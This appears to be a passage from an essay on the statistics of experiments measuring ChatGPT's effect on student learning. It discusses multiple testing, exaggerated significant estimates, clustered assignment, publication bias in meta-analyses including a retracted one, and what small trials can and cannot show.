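The supplementary regressions, which predict only whether a student improved, look more convincing. The same two characteristics reach the 5 percent level, with p-values of about 0.01 for the econometrics grade and 0.02 for digital skills in the simpler of the two supplementary models. However, in 14 independent tests, two or more results at the 5 percent level would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Neither result meets the 0.0036 threshold set by the Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment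 for multiple testing that divides 5 percent by the 14 tests.

These models add less evidence than a second experiment would, because they use the same students and scores. But they count a gain of 5 points the same as a gain of 0.1, so a few students with huge gains or losses didn't create the pattern. The coefficient on the econometrics grade is negative and significant in all 12 writing regressions, out of 24 regressions in the paper. Those 12 differ only in the statistical model and in how they treat ChatGPT use, so they amount to one result.

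The econometrics result is somewhat more credible than the digital skills result, because Noy and Zhang had already found that weaker writers gained more. A pattern that earlier research predicts is less likely to be a fluke than one found by searching through many characteristics. However, GPAX also measures ability, and its coefficient in writing has the opposite sign.

### Why significant estimates are often too large

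Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show that significant estimates from small studies tend to be larger than the true effect. A noisy study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so when the true effect is small, chance has inflated most of the significant estimates. Gelman (2017), in *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder pays too much on average.

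Their method is to assume a plausible true effect, based on evidence from outside the study, and work out what the significant results would look like if researchers repeated the study many times. For the Thai writing tasks, researchers could assume the median effect of 0.10 SD from Kraft's review of education trials, the 0.17 SD from Middlebury's essays, or Noy and Zhang's 0.45 SD.

| True effect | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration |
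|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points (0.10 SD) | 13% | 0.44 points | 3.0 times |
| 0.25 points (0.17 SD) | 28% | 0.46 points | 1.9 times |
| 0.66 points (0.45 SD) | 96% | 0.68 points | 1.03 times |

The Thai estimate of 0.43 points is about the size of a typical significant result in either of the first two rows, so the true gain could well be half as large or less. But the estimate isn't necessarily inflated, because exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results, and the researchers would presumably have reported the average scores whatever they were.

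The coefficients for student characteristics in the paper's abstract may be exaggerated, because they are the two out of 14 that were statistically significant. The coefficient for econometrics grades had to be at least 0.49 points per grade, in either direction, to be significant at the 10 percent level. If the true figure were 0.2, significant estimates would average 0.64 in size, and about one in 17 would have the wrong sign.

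The same caution applies to results that count against ChatGPT. The recall tests in Sydney covered 55 students, so only a gap of about 0.54 SD or more could be statistically significant. For the 85 students who took the later test in Brazil, the threshold was about 0.43 SD. The losses of 0.77 and 0.68 SD in these two experiments are good evidence that the students with access to ChatGPT remembered less, but the true losses may be considerably smaller.

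A large sample can also mislead if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on sex ratios suggests a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from that study would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

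This method's weakness is that it requires assuming a true effect, and a skeptic can make almost any result look exaggerated by assuming a small one. Lakens (2025) notes that Gelman has said these calculations have mainly rhetorical value, although the 2014 article recommends them for routine use. They work well as a warning about small studies but can't correct a particular estimate.

### When researchers assign whole sessions

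All the calculations so far assume that researchers assign students one by one. If everyone in a room has the same access to ChatGPT, the effect of that access gets mixed up with the effects of anything else they share, and adding more students to the room doesn't separate them.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups instead of within them. The effective sample size is the number of individually assigned students who would provide the same precision as the students assigned in groups. J-PAL calculates it by dividing the number of students by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of students per group. With 50 students per group and an ICC of only 0.07, the standard error is double what it would be if the same students were assigned individually.

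The Bocconi trial had about 81 students in each of its 13 classes, and the Aarhus experiment had about 24 in each of its six or so sessions. Their effective sample sizes would be:

| ICC | Bocconi (1,053 students) | Aarhus (141 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 585 | 115 |
| 0.05 | 211 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 117 | 43 |

At an ICC of 0.10, the Bocconi trial would be no more precise than an ordinary experiment with 117 students, which is still enough to detect an effect of 1 SD. The right ICC for these experiments is uncertain. Jakiela's *Clustering* lists ICCs of 0.01 and 0.04 for financial outcomes among neighbors in Hyderabad, but students who share a teacher may be more alike than neighbors.

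Six sessions also give researchers little information about how much sessions normally differ. If three sessions at Aarhus had the chatbot and three did not, a test that allows for this uncertainty would count an effect as significant only if it were at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2. With an ICC of 0.05, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.9 SD before adjusting for first-task scores.

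The Middlebury experiment also used the same condition for everyone in a room but largely avoided the problem. Contractor and Reyes ran two rooms at once in each of eight time slots, allowed AI in one of them, and randomly split that slot's students between the rooms. Early risers were therefore equally likely to end up in either room. Only something that happened in just one room, such as a distracting noise, could still affect a whole group.

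### Publication bias and a retraction

Combining many small studies reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when studies with disappointing results are missing. Suppose ChatGPT's true effect is 0.2 SD and 20 teams each run an experiment with two groups of 60. About four teams will get a significant result, and their estimates will average about 0.46 SD. If journals publish only those four studies, a meta-analysis will give an estimate more than twice the true effect, and its narrow confidence interval will make that estimate look reliable.

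A 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD. It also reported gains of about 0.46 SD in students' perceptions of their learning and in higher-order thinking. Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. After adjusting for publication bias, they found much smaller effects and no evidence of a benefit.

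The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publication, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". By then, other researchers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

Bartoš and co-authors then examined the wider literature in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which covers 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect to 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −1.521 and 1.908 SD, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular use of AI. The data include older educational software as well as chatbots, but studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results.

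Such adjustments rely on assumptions about which results are missing, and they often produce smaller estimates. Bartoš and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to psychology in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* and concluded that more than half of the meta-analyses overstated the effect size. Overestimation in research on AI in education may therefore be a severe form of a common problem.

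*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics education, found no sign of publication bias. The researchers search for new studies every two months and update their results. When a study's data look implausible, they ask for an explanation and exclude the study if they get no reply. In the November 2026 version, which combines 37 studies with 6,061 participants, the average gain was 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72. The average was 0.35 SD in the 12 trials that randomized individual students and 0.54 SD in the 17 studies without randomization, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Stricter selection may explain why these studies show no publication bias, but 37 studies are also too few to rule out such bias.

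Another problem, besides publication bias, is that many of the studies may have compared groups that differed in more than access to ChatGPT. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked the studies in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and in the 69-study one that Yan and colleagues had criticized. They looked at whether students with and without ChatGPT had the same teaching methods, practice for the test and amount of time. Only 3 of 46 comparisons in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and 6 of 63 in the other clearly met all three conditions. Most of the rest left out information, so some may have been sound. Counting missing information as meeting a condition raises these numbers to 29 and 43.

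Some of the studies didn't measure learning, because the ChatGPT group could also use the tool on the final test. Lawson and colleagues found seven such comparisons in the larger meta-analysis and eight in Wang and Fan's.

### What more students would not fix

With a hundred times as many students from the same two universities, the standard error of the writing gain in the Thai experiment would fall from 0.18 to 0.018 points. The estimate would be much more precise, but it would still cover only how much an early version of ChatGPT helped Thai economics students with a few short, paid tasks.

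Randomization doesn't make the participants typical of students. People who sign up for a paid experiment may be more curious than their classmates or have more free time. Asirvatham and colleagues avoided this at Bocconi by running their experiment unannounced in class, although they still missed anyone who skipped class that day. In Thailand, no participant had a GPAX below 2.50, so the results provide no evidence about students who are close to failing.

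The tasks are also a sample, and a much smaller one than the students. The Thai experiment had 121 students but only two sets of writing tasks, which included brainstorming, giving feedback on a text, composing tweets and summarizing documents. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which students were recruited, but not for the choice of tasks. That choice could matter, because the experiments with law students found that AI helped with some assignments and not with others.

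Results also become outdated as models change, but it is hard to say whether newer models produce larger or smaller gains. Strohmaier and colleagues grouped their studies by the year of the technology. The average gain was 0.42 SD with AI from 2022 and 0.74 SD with AI from 2025, but the intervals overlap widely and the evidence for a difference is weak.

They found stronger evidence that the length of a study matters. The average gain was 0.39 SD for one hour of work with AI and rose by 0.14 SD with each doubling of the time. Longer studies may differ in other ways, such as having a teacher present, and these figures are for learning mathematics, not for work done with a chatbot. Still, they give little reason to assume that a result from a 20-minute session holds for a semester.

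### What small experiments do well

A sample of 120 is large enough to detect a large effect or rule one out. The interval for the Thai writing gain has an upper limit of 0.54 SD, so a gain as large as the one at Bocconi is very unlikely for those tasks and students. With a sample this size, a university can test in an afternoon whether ChatGPT has a large effect on a particular kind of assignment.

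Researchers can also observe 120 students much more closely than 10,000, as they did at Middlebury with proctors and chat logs. In a large trial based on course grades, researchers may not know whether the comparison group used ChatGPT at home.

Small experiments could be more precise without more students. The Thai writing scores were very noisy, so averaging over more tasks would help. Having three writing sessions in each condition instead of one would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.50 to about 0.29 points, if the true gain is similar for all students. However, each student would spend two hours writing instead of 40 minutes.

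Several universities could also run the same experiment and agree in advance to publish every result. Four experiments the size of the Thai one would together have a minimum detectable effect of 0.25 points. If each university also wrote its own tasks, the four results would give a first idea of how much the effect depends on the place and the assignment, which an experiment with 484 students doing the same tasks at one university could not.
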